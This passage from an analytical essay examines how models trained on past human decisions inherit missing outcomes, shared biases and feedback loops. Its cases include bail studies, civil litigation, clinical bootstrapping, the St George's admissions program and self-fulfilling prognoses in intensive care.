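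Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those they released missed court. An accurate model of the judges' decisions would have given this group an average release probability of about 0.49. That probability would be poor advice to a judge if, as the law says, her decision should depend on whether the defendant will return to court.

Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with the missing outcomes by comparing judges, some of whom were much more lenient than others. Cases reached the judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. If lenient judges release 90 defendants out of 100 and stricter ones release 80, the researchers can have the algorithm pick 10 more to jail from the lenient judges' 90, whose behaviour is on record. They can then count how many missed court dates this would have prevented and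 compare the result with what the stricter judges achieved. They don't need to know what the 10 people jailed by the lenient judges would have done. In the real data, the algorithm's choices reduced missed court dates by roughly one and a half to two times as much as the stricter judges' choices did.

This method can't test the release of someone whom even lenient judges jailed. In the study's most widely quoted estimates, an algorithm could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without more missed dates. For these estimates, the researchers had to use released defendants with similar records to predict how some jailed defendants would have behaved. They also tested less favourable assumptions, but the estimates still depend more on assumptions than the comparison between judges does.

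Changing the target also changes the bridge premise. A judge who cares about whether a defendant will lose his job or hurt someone might reasonably depart from a ranking based on missed court dates. Kleinberg and colleagues called this problem "omitted payoff bias". Outcomes also depend partly on luck. If a judge releases someone with a 5% chance of fleeing and he flees, the label counts against a decision that may have been sound. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) argues that outcomes directly measure decision quality only under strong assumptions, such as that the decision maker had enough information to learn the real probabilities.

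### What later research added

The New York study simulated what would have happened if judges had followed the algorithm. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge had to choose between cash bail and release without a deposit. In a random half of cases, the judge also saw a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score calculated from criminal history and age. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests.

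Randomisation solves part of the selective labels problem. Suppose each half has 1,000 cases, and the judge releases 550 people who stay out of trouble without the score and 560 with it. Because the halves were created by chance, each should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. Nobody knows that number, but if it is N, the judge needlessly imposes bail on N − 550 people without the score and N − 560 with it. The difference is 10 whatever N is, so the researchers can measure whether the score helps without knowing how many mistakes the judge makes in total.

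In the real trial, seeing the score led the judge to follow its recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often but did not significantly change her error rate. Following the recommendations automatically would have been harsher, imposing cash bail on more people who would not have been rearrested. The same was true of Llama 3, an open language model to which the researchers gave the same information. The researchers could only calculate ranges for these comparisons, because no arrestees in the trial had their bail decided by a machine alone.

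This is hard to reconcile with a general claim that predicting the defendant's behavior works better than relying on the judge. But it does not refute the New York study. The Wisconsin score uses a fixed formula, while Kleinberg and colleagues trained their model on a very large local dataset. The Wisconsin results reported here also concern new crimes rather than missed court dates. They are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases in a single county. Llama 3 is also far behind current models.

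Ben-Michael and colleagues also had to define an error. They count cash bail as correct when the person would have committed a new crime if released without it. They acknowledge that the right decision might also depend on what the person would do under cash bail. If the person would commit the crime either way, bail would not prevent it, and it is less clear that the judge should impose it.

In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) cite figures showing that more than 60% of the US population lives in places that use risk tools before trial. They argue that introducing a predictive tool is a change of policy, so people should evaluate how it affects decisions and lives as well as how well it predicts. In their account, a system that warned Wisconsin schools which students might drop out had weak or no effects on student success.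 A school can correctly predict that a student will drop out without knowing what would keep her there.

Outcome labels can also become unreliable after a model starts making decisions. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which a model accepts only one type of person, and everyone of that type succeeds. If the builders retrain it on the people it accepted, it will look perfect on the new data, whatever would have happened to the people it rejected.

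In medicine, some researchers turn to expert judgment when outcomes are missing. If doctors withdraw life support from a patient they expect never to recover, nobody finds out whether they were right. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) separates patients whose outcomes are certain from those whose treatment hid the outcome. For the second group, it compares the model's predictions with experts' guesses about what would have happened. An older proposal, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), draws on cases where experts reliably make the same decision. A builder who trains a model on outcomes to avoid relying on expert judgment may therefore still need that judgment, at least for cases where experts' decisions hid the outcome.

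### Which disputes reach a ruling

Civil courts have a selection problem of their own, because the parties can settle before a judge decides anything. In an influential model from 1984, Priest and Klein proposed that a dispute goes to trial when the two sides disagree about the plaintiff's chances by more than they would save by settling. In a simple version, with J for the sum at stake, they go to trial if

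(plaintiff's estimate − defendant's estimate) × J > total cost of a trial

Suppose a plaintiff would get $100,000 if she won at trial, and a trial would cost each side $15,000. If she thinks she has an 80% chance of winning and the defendant thinks her chance is 60%, their estimates of her expected award differ by $20,000. This is less than the $30,000 they would spend on a trial, so they can both gain by settling. If the defendant thinks her chance is only 40%, the estimates differ by $40,000, and they go to trial.

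Close cases are the most likely to reach a judge, so the cases that judges decide are not a fair sample of disputes. Suppose landlords who keep a deposit without an inventory of the flat nearly always lose. Most of them know this and return the deposit. The few who go to court have other evidence, such as dated photographs, and half of them win. A model trained only on the rulings, with no record of that evidence, will give any landlord without an inventory an even chance of winning. That prediction might encourage other landlords to keep deposits they should return.

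Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, studied 102,721 US civil cases filed between 1996 and 2022, including those that settled. Plaintiffs lost 44% of the cases, won 22% and settled 34%. Their win rate is a third (22 out of 66) if a model's builder drops the settlements, and 56% if the builder counts settlements as wins, the choice that Vanderstichele worried about. Neither figure simply measures how often plaintiffs deserved to win, since a defendant may pay to get rid of a bad claim, and a plaintiff may settle a good one for very little because she needs the money now.

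The data only partly fit the idea that easy cases settle. Lera and colleagues found that settlement was most common among cases of intermediate predictability. One possible reason is that the most predictable cases include many that end without a real contest. In US state courts, companies often bring large numbers of routine, low-value claims against people who have no lawyer. If a borrower never responds, the lender can win without anyone checking whether the debt was real. Many such wins would make the next one easy to predict but would be poor evidence that the next borrower owes the money.

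A plaintiff loss in this dataset can also be a judgment for the defendant or a dismissal, on the merits or on procedural grounds. Someone who filed a good claim a week late gets the same label as someone who invented a claim. Anyone building a model to identify well-founded claims would have to separate these cases, which is often difficult to do from court records. Lera and colleagues cite research showing that the official codes for how cases ended are frequently wrong.

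Good lawyers can also change the result. Lera and colleagues included the past win rates of law firms and judges in their model because earlier research had found that both help to predict outcomes. More detailed information about the facts, the judge and the lawyers improved forecasts in predictable cases but helped little in unpredictable ones. An insurer has good reason to use this information when setting money aside for a claim, but a judge shouldn't rule against someone for having hired a weak firm. A model trained without the firms' names still learns from cases that people lost through bad advocacy.

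Many earlier studies also gave their models facts that the court wrote down with its decision, which was one of Pasquale and Cashwell's complaints about research on the European Court of Human Rights. A court's summary may leave out facts the judge found irrelevant, and a model trained on it learns from a version of the dispute that the judge has already partly decided. Lera and colleagues used only documents filed before the case ended, and 61% of their forecasts of a win, loss or settlement were correct. The European study involved a different task, so the accuracy figures are not directly comparable.

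Time pressure is even harder to detect in the data. A judge with forty bail hearings in a morning may grant whatever the prosecutor asks for, and her order will look the same as one she thought about for an hour. All the judges in a court may also share a bias. The charity in the grant example could fix some of this by having its panel record why it refused each application, which would separate applicants refused because the money had run out from those judged not needy enough. It would still have no files on people in district B who heard about the refusals and never applied.

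## Whether a model keeps or removes the errors of experts

Experts make mistakes even when they have enough time, the relevant facts and the right question. When a model learns from many decisions, only some of these mistakes cancel out.

### Bias and noise

Suppose the right sentence for a certain kind of crime is θ months, and judge i imposes

Yᵢ = θ + b + eᵢ

Here b is a bias that all the judges share. The noise, eᵢ, averages zero, has a spread (standard deviation) of s, and is independent from one decision to the next. The average of n sentences misses the right answer by b + ē, where ē is the average of the n noise terms. The square of this error is b² + 2bē + ē². The middle term averages zero because ē does, and the last averages s²/n because independent errors partly cancel. So

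expected squared error = b² + s²/n

If the judges are two months too harsh on average (b = 2) and their sentences have a spread of six months (s = 6), the errors are as follows.

| Sentences averaged | Expected squared error | Square root, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 + 36 = 40 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 4 + 9 = 13 | 3.6 |
| 36 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 2.2 |
| Very many | 4 | 2.0 |

A model that minimises squared error over a very large number of such cases returns roughly the average sentence, so its error is 4, compared with 40 for the typical judge it learned from. But the model still has all of the judges' shared bias.

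The model's builders would not notice the bias from the data. The labels give only the sum of the right answer and the bias, θ + b, so a right answer of 24 months with a bias of 2 produces the same labels as a right answer of 26 with no bias. Testing the model on further decisions by the same judges would not reveal the bias either.

Squared error also doesn't show how the mistakes are distributed among defendants. If the noise follows a bell curve, human judges give about 63% of defendants sentences that are too long and the rest sentences that are too short. Under the model, everyone serves two months too many. The average excess is two months either way, so the model removes the random variation without making sentences less harsh on average. It scores better because squared error counts one person serving eight extra months as being as bad as sixteen people serving two each. This builds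 in a moral judgment that large injustices matter more, which many people would share.

Whether an error counts as noise also depends on whose decisions the model learns from. Suppose that 20 of the 36 in the example comes from lasting differences between judges and 16 from day-to-day variation in each judge's decisions. A model trained on one judge's decisions removes only the 16, so its expected squared error is 4 + 20 = 24. A model trained on many judges' decisions also removes the 20, which leaves an expected squared error of 4.

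### Models that beat the experts they copied

Psychologists tested this idea long before modern machine learning. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, describes a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who judges how likely each caller is to attempt suicide. The psychologist has learned something from experience, but is sometimes tired, bored or distracted, and would not always judge the same call the same way. Goldberg asked whether a formula fitted to the psychologist's judgments, without information about what the callers went on to do, could be more accurate than the psychologist.

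Goldberg tested this using ratings from 29 clinical psychologists. They had rated 861 psychiatric patients on how likely they were to be psychotic rather than neurotic, using 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the scores that best reproduced the ratings. He then compared both the ratings and the formula's results with the patients' actual diagnoses, which hospitals and clinics had made using fuller information.

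The psychologists' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the formulas averaged 0.31. Of the 29 formulas, 25 were more accurate than the psychologist they were modeled on. When Goldberg built the formulas from only a seventh of the patients and tested them on the rest, 79% of the formulas were still more accurate than their psychologist.

An equation for the accuracy of a judge explains the result:

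accuracy of judge = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

accuracy of model = G × Rₑ

Rₑ is how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnosis, and G is how closely the judge's formula agrees with that best one. Rₛ is how well the formula reproduces the judge's ratings, and C measures any skill the judge has that a weighted sum misses. The averages were G = 0.68, Rₑ = 0.46, Rₛ = 0.77 and C = 0.08. The formula's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46, or about 0.31. For the judge, inconsistency lowers the first term to 0.24, and the second term adds about 0.05. The total of 0.29 differs slightly from 0.28 because these are averages over 29 people. The formula therefore loses about 0.05 by missing some of the judge's skill but gains about 0.07 by being consistent.

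Copying a judge does not change G, however, because the model weights the evidence the same way the judge did. With the best weights, a formula's accuracy would have been 0.46, and the formulas copied from the psychologists closed only about a sixth of the gap between the psychologists' accuracy and that figure. Most of the psychologists' shortfall came from how they weighted the evidence.

Goldberg also averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient. This average had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.33 for a formula fitted to it. We would expect this from the bias-and-noise calculation, because averaging 29 people's ratings had already removed most of the noise, leaving little for the formula to remove.

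The experiment does not test for errors that shift every rating by the same amount. A correlation measures whether people put the patients in the right order, and it would be the same if every psychologist had rated every patient two steps too psychotic. Similarly, judges who all gave sentences two months too long could still get a perfect score.

### What the experts contributed

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compares five such tasks, including Goldberg's. In each, a model of the judges predicted the right answer better than the judges did. But Dawes and Corrigan had also tried formulas with random weights. They chose only the direction of each factor, so that better grades, for example, always counted in a student's favour, and drew the size of each weight at random, 10,000 times for each task. The table gives average correlations with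 the right answer.

| Task | People | Models of those people | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling psychosis from neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

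Random weights did about as well as the models of people, and equal weights did better in every task. This undermines the natural explanation that a model does well because it extracts an expert's wise policy from erratic behaviour. Dawes concludes that people are good at knowing which factors matter and in which direction, but bad at combining them. A formula can use people's knowledge of the factors and their direction without copying any past decisions.

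These results show that a model of experts' decisions can do at least as well as the experts on these tasks, contrary to what some critics assume. But they also weaken the case for using such a model, because an admissions committee that wanted better decisions could have agreed on three factors and added them up. That would have been easier to explain to applicants than a model of the committee's past decisions.

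Some of the evidence is thin. The people predicting grades were graduate students rather than experienced experts, and the comparison with Oregon's admissions committee covered only 23 students, all of whom had been admitted. A study by Libby also appeared to be an exception. In it, 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt and were right 74% of the time, while their models were right 72% of the time. Goldberg later rescaled the financial ratios and found that 72% of the models then beat their loan officers. Dividing each firm's assets by its liabilities correctly classified 80% of the firms. The general finding has held up, and Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, note that several meta-analyses support it.

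In all these tasks, researchers could check the judges against a known answer, such as a diagnosis or a bankruptcy. Goldberg recommends the method for cases where no such answer is available, assuming that the same result would hold. That assumption is reasonable for the suicide prevention centre, where what happens to callers is a matter of fact, even though the psychologist often doesn't learn it. It is less clearly reasonable for a question such as whether a nurse ought to accept a patient's refusal, where consistency helps only if the experts' usual judgment is roughly right.

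The researchers knew that a model would keep the mistakes experts shared. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning by Cronbach and Gleser that if judges have common misconceptions about some piece of information, a model of them will also weight it badly. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (2020) gives an example from agriculture, in which experts rated 500 ears of corn and largely agreed. A model of a typical expert closely matched their ratings but correlated only weakly with the crop the corn produced. The model did show that the experts gave too much weight to the length of the ear.

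### The admissions program at St George's

The selectors at St George's Hospital Medical School in London shared a more harmful habit than overrating long ears of corn. The school received about 2,000 applications a year, and Geoffrey Franglen, a staff member, wrote a program to choose which applicants to interview. *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, reports that the program was meant to save work and that people hoped it would also eliminate inconsistencies among the admissions staff. Franglen based it on a careful analysis of how the staff chose applicants and modified it until, by 1979, its scores had a correlation of 90–95% with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 it was doing all the initial selection.

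The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from racial minorities were less likely to get an interview, whatever their academic record.

Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, discovered this in November 1986 when he walked past an office where an administrator, William Evans, was using the program. Collier (2020) recalls in *A racist episode a necessary reminder* that he asked Evans to enter the applicant on the screen as a white man, which gave a score of 19. He then asked Evans to change the applicant to a non-white woman, and the score rose to 37. Lower scores were better, so the man would have been interviewed and the woman rejected.

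Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race. Since the school interviewed about a quarter of its applicants, that equals about one interview place in eight. According to a government answer in Hansard's *St. George's Medical School* (1988), the Commission published its report on 25 February 1988, and the school accepted the allegations as proven and revised its procedures. The school later offered places to three people it had rejected.

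The program applied one standard to everyone and closely matched the panel's decisions, as its makers wanted. But the panel was biased, and the high correlation only confirmed that Franglen had copied the panel's decisions well. *A Blot on the Profession* likewise states that the program was "merely reflecting" a bias "already in the system".

That may understate how much the program discriminated. Even with a correlation of 90–95%, it could have discriminated more than the decisions it copied, as the cut-off did in the grant-panel example. The editorial doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't compare interview rates before and after the school introduced the program. Franglen told Collier, "It used to be worse."

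Still, the copy made the bias much easier to prove. A panel can't forget an applicant's file and grade it again with only the name changed, but Evans could run the equivalent test on the program in seconds. The school also had a higher share of students with non-European names than most London medical schools (12%, compared with 5% at Westminster, for example). We can't conclude much from those figures without knowing who applied, but it is quite possible that other schools discriminated more and escaped an inquiry because they had no program to test.

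The bias persisted even though the program could be tested. Collier writes that a senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong. Evans raised concerns in 1984, and his manager told him to keep them confidential. The Commission criticised the staff because many had no idea what the program contained and those who knew had not reported it. It recommended that everyone involved in selection should find out what such a program contains, and that no one person should have sole responsibility for any stage. The bias came to light when someone looked at the scores and believed that race should not affect them. The Race Relations Act set that standard, which could not have come from the panel's past choices.

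### Using models to find bias in court

Models that copy judges might also expose their habits. In *Machine Learning and the Rule of Law*, Chen proposes using models of judicial decisions to detect when improper influences affect rulings. He cites evidence that US asylum judges are two percentage points more likely to deny an application if they granted the previous one, and that football results, the weather and defendants' birthdays also affect rulings.

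Chen suggests that influences such as a bad mood or a prejudice matter most when a judge has no strong reason to decide either way. If a model predicts a judge's rulings well from the legally relevant facts in most cases but poorly in a certain group, he suggests that the judge may be "indifferent" in that group, so these influences can determine the ruling.

Poor predictions can also have an innocent explanation, since the judge may be responding to something important that the data omit, such as whether an applicant's testimony was believable. Good predictions are ambiguous too. Chen and colleagues studied about half a million US asylum decisions and could predict 80% of outcomes from information available by the date of the decision, and 78% from what was known when the case opened. Judges granted only about 35% of applications, so always guessing "denied" would have been right about 65%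 of the time. Even so, it is worrying that the hearing seems to have added so little. Some judges may have made up their minds in advance, although, as Chen accepts, a war in the applicant's country can properly settle a case before anyone testifies.

Predictability is therefore little more than a reason to look more closely at a judge. The evidence of error is stronger when a model shows that something plainly irrelevant, such as a football result, changes the outcome. But somebody has to decide what is irrelevant. That takes no theory of law in the case of football, but lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether a defendant's remorse should affect the sentence.

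Chen also warns that accuracy in predicting rulings does not measure how well a model captures what the law should be, because the most accurate model will also use the improper influences. In the sentencing example, suppose judges add two months after the local team loses and subtract two after it wins, and the team wins half its games. These shifts account for 4 of the 36 units of noise. A model that does not know the results averages over them, and its squared error relative to the right sentence stays at 4. Adding the results as a feature lowers the average squared error in predicting the judges' sentences from 36 to 32, so a builder who compared the two models on that measure would choose the new one. But the new model is four months too harsh after a loss and exactly right after a win, so its average squared error relative to the right sentence doubles to 8.

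### What the research on judges shows so far

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, March 2026) reviews evidence on AI in bail, sentencing and parole. Most of it concerns tools that predict what defendants will do, but one result matches Goldberg's. In the New York bail study, a model trained to predict the judges' own decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges did. So the advantage of a consistent copy extends beyond psychologists reading questionnaires to judges deciding bail.

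The same judges also shared the mistake of giving too much weight to the current charge. They released high-risk people accused of minor crimes and treated low-risk people accused of serious crimes as dangerous. A model of their decisions would make this mistake more consistently than they did.

Averaging can also discard skill. The review describes a study of 62 judges by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in which some judges made better decisions than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendations. These judges were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or violent charges. The unsuccessful ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which did not predict misconduct particularly well. A model trained on all 62 would mix the two approaches. Copying the successful judges would be better, but the researchers could identify them only because they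 had data on misconduct. Goldberg likewise found no dependable way to identify his best psychologist without the diagnoses, although that psychologist, at 0.39, beat the average of all 29.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that AI tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. One meta-analysis of 22 observational studies found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Judges often override the tools' recommendations, so defendants may never benefit from a formula's theoretical advantage. Nearly all this evidence comes from the United States, and most of the tools in use rely on older statistical methods, so the evidence is of little use for judging what current models could do.

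### Two students and a driving program

Shared leanings can also enter through people's preferences between actions, a common source of training data for current AI systems. In *The Ethical Decision Head* (August 2026), Mbrice, Ali and colleagues trained a program to choose between staying on course, swerving left and swerving right when a car cannot avoid a collision. The program's stated objective was utilitarian, which here meant hitting as few pedestrians as possible. Written rules gave the correct action in each of 200 scenarios.

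The researchers showed people pairs of possible manoeuvres and asked which was more ethically appropriate. They used the answers to fit a reward model, a formula that gives higher scores to the manoeuvres people prefer. The program then learned to choose actions with high scores, but it chose the utilitarian action in only 42.5% of the test scenarios. When the researchers removed the human preferences and rewarded the program directly, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%.

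Mbrice and colleagues attribute the drift to raters who rewarded self-sacrifice and disliked actively redirecting harm. If they are right, the reward model accurately learned its raters' preferences, which conflict with utilitarianism. A utilitarian would call that a bias, but someone who thinks it wrong to steer a car into a bystander would not.

A dislike of redirecting harm doesn't explain all the results, however. It should discourage swerving in either direction, but the trained program swerved right and never left, even though left was the correct answer in half the scenarios. The researchers also trained a version whose correct answer was always to stay on course, and they take its success as proof that the training method worked. This is a weak check, because a program can pass it while ignoring the scenario. Some of the drift may therefore have come from a poorly fitted reward model.

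The preferences came from two people, whom the researchers recruited from a college population because they had never studied ethical theory. Mbrice and colleagues therefore limit their finding to that pair. With so few raters, they cannot tell whether the program learned a leaning that most people share or the quirks of two students. Hiring more raters would help only if it learned the quirks.

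## Whether using a model makes past outcomes harder to leave

A judge who thinks the usual award for an injury is too low can award more in the next case. If she consults a model of past awards, its output may pull her back towards the usual figure, and the builders then train the next version on data that includes her award. The charity in the grant example created this kind of loop when it retrained its model on a year of the model's own decisions. Unlike most decision makers, though, the charity followed its model in every case.

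### The loop in numbers

Suppose the usual award has been 100, and judges now think that 140 is right. In each case they give the model's suggestion a weight of 0.8 and their own view a weight of 0.2:

award = 0.8 × suggestion + 0.2 × 140

The model first suggests 100, so the judges award 80 + 28 = 108. If the builders retrain the model on that round of awards, it suggests 108 next time, and the judges award 114.4. In the third round they award 119.5. After t rounds,

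award = 140 − 40 × 0.8ᵗ

The gap shrinks by a fifth each round, and awards come within 1 of the judges' view in the seventeenth round. Awards eventually converge on 140 with any weight below 1, but with a weight of 1 they stay at 100, whatever the judges privately think. So this loop delays change, and blocks it only when no one departs from the model.

Seventeen rounds could mean four months of weekly retraining or seventeen years of annual retraining. The delay also depends on what the builders do with the new awards.

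| What the builders do | Awards in the first three rounds | Round in which awards pass 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on the latest round only | 108, 114.4, 119.5 | 4th |
| Retrain on every award so far, with an original file the size of one round | 108, 111.2, 113.1 | 15th |
| Never retrain | 108, 108, 108 | Never |

Of the three models here, the one that nobody retrains entrenches the past most, although critics often blame retraining for this. Its suggestion stays the same while the judges keep pushing outcomes upwards.

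The weight of 0.8 need not mean that every judge compromises. The average award is the same in every round if one judge in five awards 140 and the other four adopt the suggestion. In that case, whether the dissenters move the model depends on its loss function. They gradually move a model that minimises squared error, because it returns the average, but a model that minimises absolute error returns the median, which stays at 100 for as long as most judges follow it. Similarly, in yes-or-no decisions with a cut-off at 0.5, a steady minority of one in five never changes the answer. The result that any departure is enough in the end therefore holds for models that average.

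It also assumes that the judges keep thinking 140 is right. If their view instead moves a tenth of the way towards each round's award after that round, awards and opinions meet at about 129, 11 points short of the full change.

But judges looked at past awards before anyone built a model. If they already gave the usual award a weight of 0.7, awards would have reached 126.3 in the third round without the model, so it is responsible only for the difference between 126.3 and 119.5. The model's real weight may also be much lower than 0.8. In the Wisconsin bail trial, seeing a recommendation made the judge only slightly more likely to follow it. The new view may also be no better than the old one, and if 140 is a passing fashion, the delay is a benefit.

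### When a regularity has become a norm

In *Technohybridism*, Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) ask when a regularity that starts in a machine has become a norm among the machine's users. They write about wording, such as language-model phrases that teachers adopt in their feedback and then write into marking criteria. The paper is conceptual and does not claim that this has happened in any particular school. But its three markers of a norm also apply to decisions.

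- **Correction:** people or automatic checks treat departures as errors and bring them into line.
- **Expectation:** people expect others to conform and believe that others expect the same of them, so a departure calls for justification.
- **Codification:** the regularity enters templates, guidelines or training materials that bind later users.

An award of 100 meets all three conditions if a supervisor questions any higher award, lawyers on both sides center their arguments on 100, and the ministry prints 100 in a table.

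Liapis and Panagopoulos hold that machine outputs have no authority of their own, and that any norm comes from how people use them. As with Jellinek's thesis, the markers can show that people treat 100 as the right award, but not that it is right.

Each marker makes departures harder, which moves the weight in the calculation towards 1. Familiarity can also change what people think is right, as in the case where awards stopped at 129. Liapis and Panagopoulos call this normative feedback. It happens even if nobody retrains the model, because people learn from its output.

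Courts had compensation tables long before machine learning, so finding a marker in a court that uses a model does not show that the model caused it. Liapis and Panagopoulos therefore compare what people do with what they would have done if they had adopted nothing from the machine. For decisions, that means comparing similar courts, hospitals or cases with and without the model.

### When a prognosis makes itself true

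In intensive care, a prediction can bring about the death it predicts. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (2021) describes Hans, a 62-year-old in a coma after a cardiac arrest. His doctors expect him to have an extremely poor quality of life if he ever wakes. They and his family agree to withdraw life support, and he dies. The decision may well have been reasonable, but even if the prognosis was wrong, Hans's file will show a patient with a poor prognosis who died.

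*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) distinguishes prophecies that change an outcome from those that change only how it comes about. When doctors stop treatment because they predict that a patient will die, the prediction causes his death if he would otherwise have recovered, but changes only the manner of it if he would have died anyway. The patient's record is labelled as a death in both cases. A model trained on such labels may therefore learn when doctors used to stop treatment, as well as how dangerous each injury was. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (2026) raises this concern about its own model, which is for patients in neurological intensive care.

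There is some evidence that mistaken human prognoses have led to deaths. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025), experts assessed 1,431 patients who died after doctors limited or withdrew life support. The experts thought that 913 of these patients (63.8%) had a chance of recovery. It doesn't follow that 913 people died needlessly, because the chance may have been small and nobody can now observe whether they would have recovered. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* (2026), a review of research on severe brain injury, includes more direct evidence from a few documented cases in which doctors delayed withdrawal to allow organ donation and the patient recovered well. Because early prognosis is so uncertain, the Neurocritical Care Society recommends waiting at least 72 hours.

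Doctors made these decisions, and *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) uses a hypothetical example to show what a model could add. ECMO, a machine that oxygenates a patient's blood outside the body, is scarce and risky, so a hospital decides not to offer it to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. A model trained on data from 2015 to 2020 predicts 9% for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. She doesn't get ECMO, and she dies. Other patients like her also go without it and die, so when the hospital retrains the model on the new data, it predicts 0% for such patients.

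This loop is worse than the one in the injury awards. Even judges who followed the model completely kept awards where they were, but acting on the ECMO prediction changes what happens to the patients, which lowers the prediction from 9% to 0%. If ECMO improved enough to save many of these patients, the hospital's data would not show it. The 10% rule is a clear case of codification. Real hospitals use such rules too, often adopting a prediction model together with a threshold for treatment.

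### Why the usual checks can miss the harm

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a hospital can miss the problem even if it monitors the model's accuracy. The usual measure of accuracy is the AUC. For a model that predicts survival, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The AUC is 0.5 for a useless model and 1 for a perfect one.

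In one example, a hospital has given radiotherapy to everyone with a certain late-stage cancer, and experts advise it to treat fewer people. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, then stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours because they have the worst prospects. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients who benefited most.

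With invented numbers, suppose there are 100 patients of each kind.

| | Slow-growing: survive six months | Fast-growing: survive six months | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, with everyone treated | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| After, with only slow-growing tumours treated | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Twenty more people die within six months, but the model appears to perform better than before. It separates survivors from the dead more sharply because the hospital has made outcomes worse for the group that was already worse off.

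Suppose a hospital used to treat everyone, the treatment helps everyone, and the hospital now reserves it for patients predicted to do well. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' simple setting with two groups of patients, the model's AUC never falls after this change, however many people the change harms. In their simulations, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even without unusually strong treatment effects.

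The opposite mistake is also possible. If a warning system for septic shock leads doctors to treat high-risk patients in time, the predicted crisis may not occur. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that the system then appears to exaggerate the risk, so the hospital may abandon it even though it helped patients.

Another check, called calibration, compares predicted rates with actual ones. It would reveal a change in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours but only 20% now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, it has made no difference to outcomes and so was useless for choosing treatments. But a hospital might respond to the failed check by retraining the model. The new model would predict 20%, match the new data perfectly, and give the hospital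 even more reason to withhold treatment.

These results show how the harm could happen and go unnoticed, but not that it has happened, since the patients are simulated and the proofs assume that the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. Evidence from real use would be hard to find even if the problem were common. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) cites a study of the medical AI devices that US regulators approved between 2015 and 2020, which found that hardly anyone had evaluated them after deployment. The most informative test would be to give the model to randomly chosen hospital teams and compare their patients' outcomes with those of teams without it.

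*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests, as a partial remedy, giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This would weaken the loop, but the selective labels problem would remain, since patients whose doctors kept treating them despite a poor prognosis probably had better chances than those whose doctors stopped.

### Showing doctors what their colleagues would do

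Some models are trained on doctors' judgments instead of patient outcomes. For *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026) invited 75 intensive-care doctors at two Amsterdam hospitals to decide 25 invented cases, and 36 of them finished. For each patient, the doctors chose whether to continue life support, continue it for a trial week, or withdraw it. A doctor with a real patient can now enter twelve facts into the model, such as age and frailty, and see what percentage of colleagues would make each choice. In one example, 9% would continue life support.

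This avoids the loop through the death records, because the labels don't depend on who lived. The system also revealed that a patient's expected length of stay had no significant effect on the doctors' choices, although they had said in advance that it would matter.

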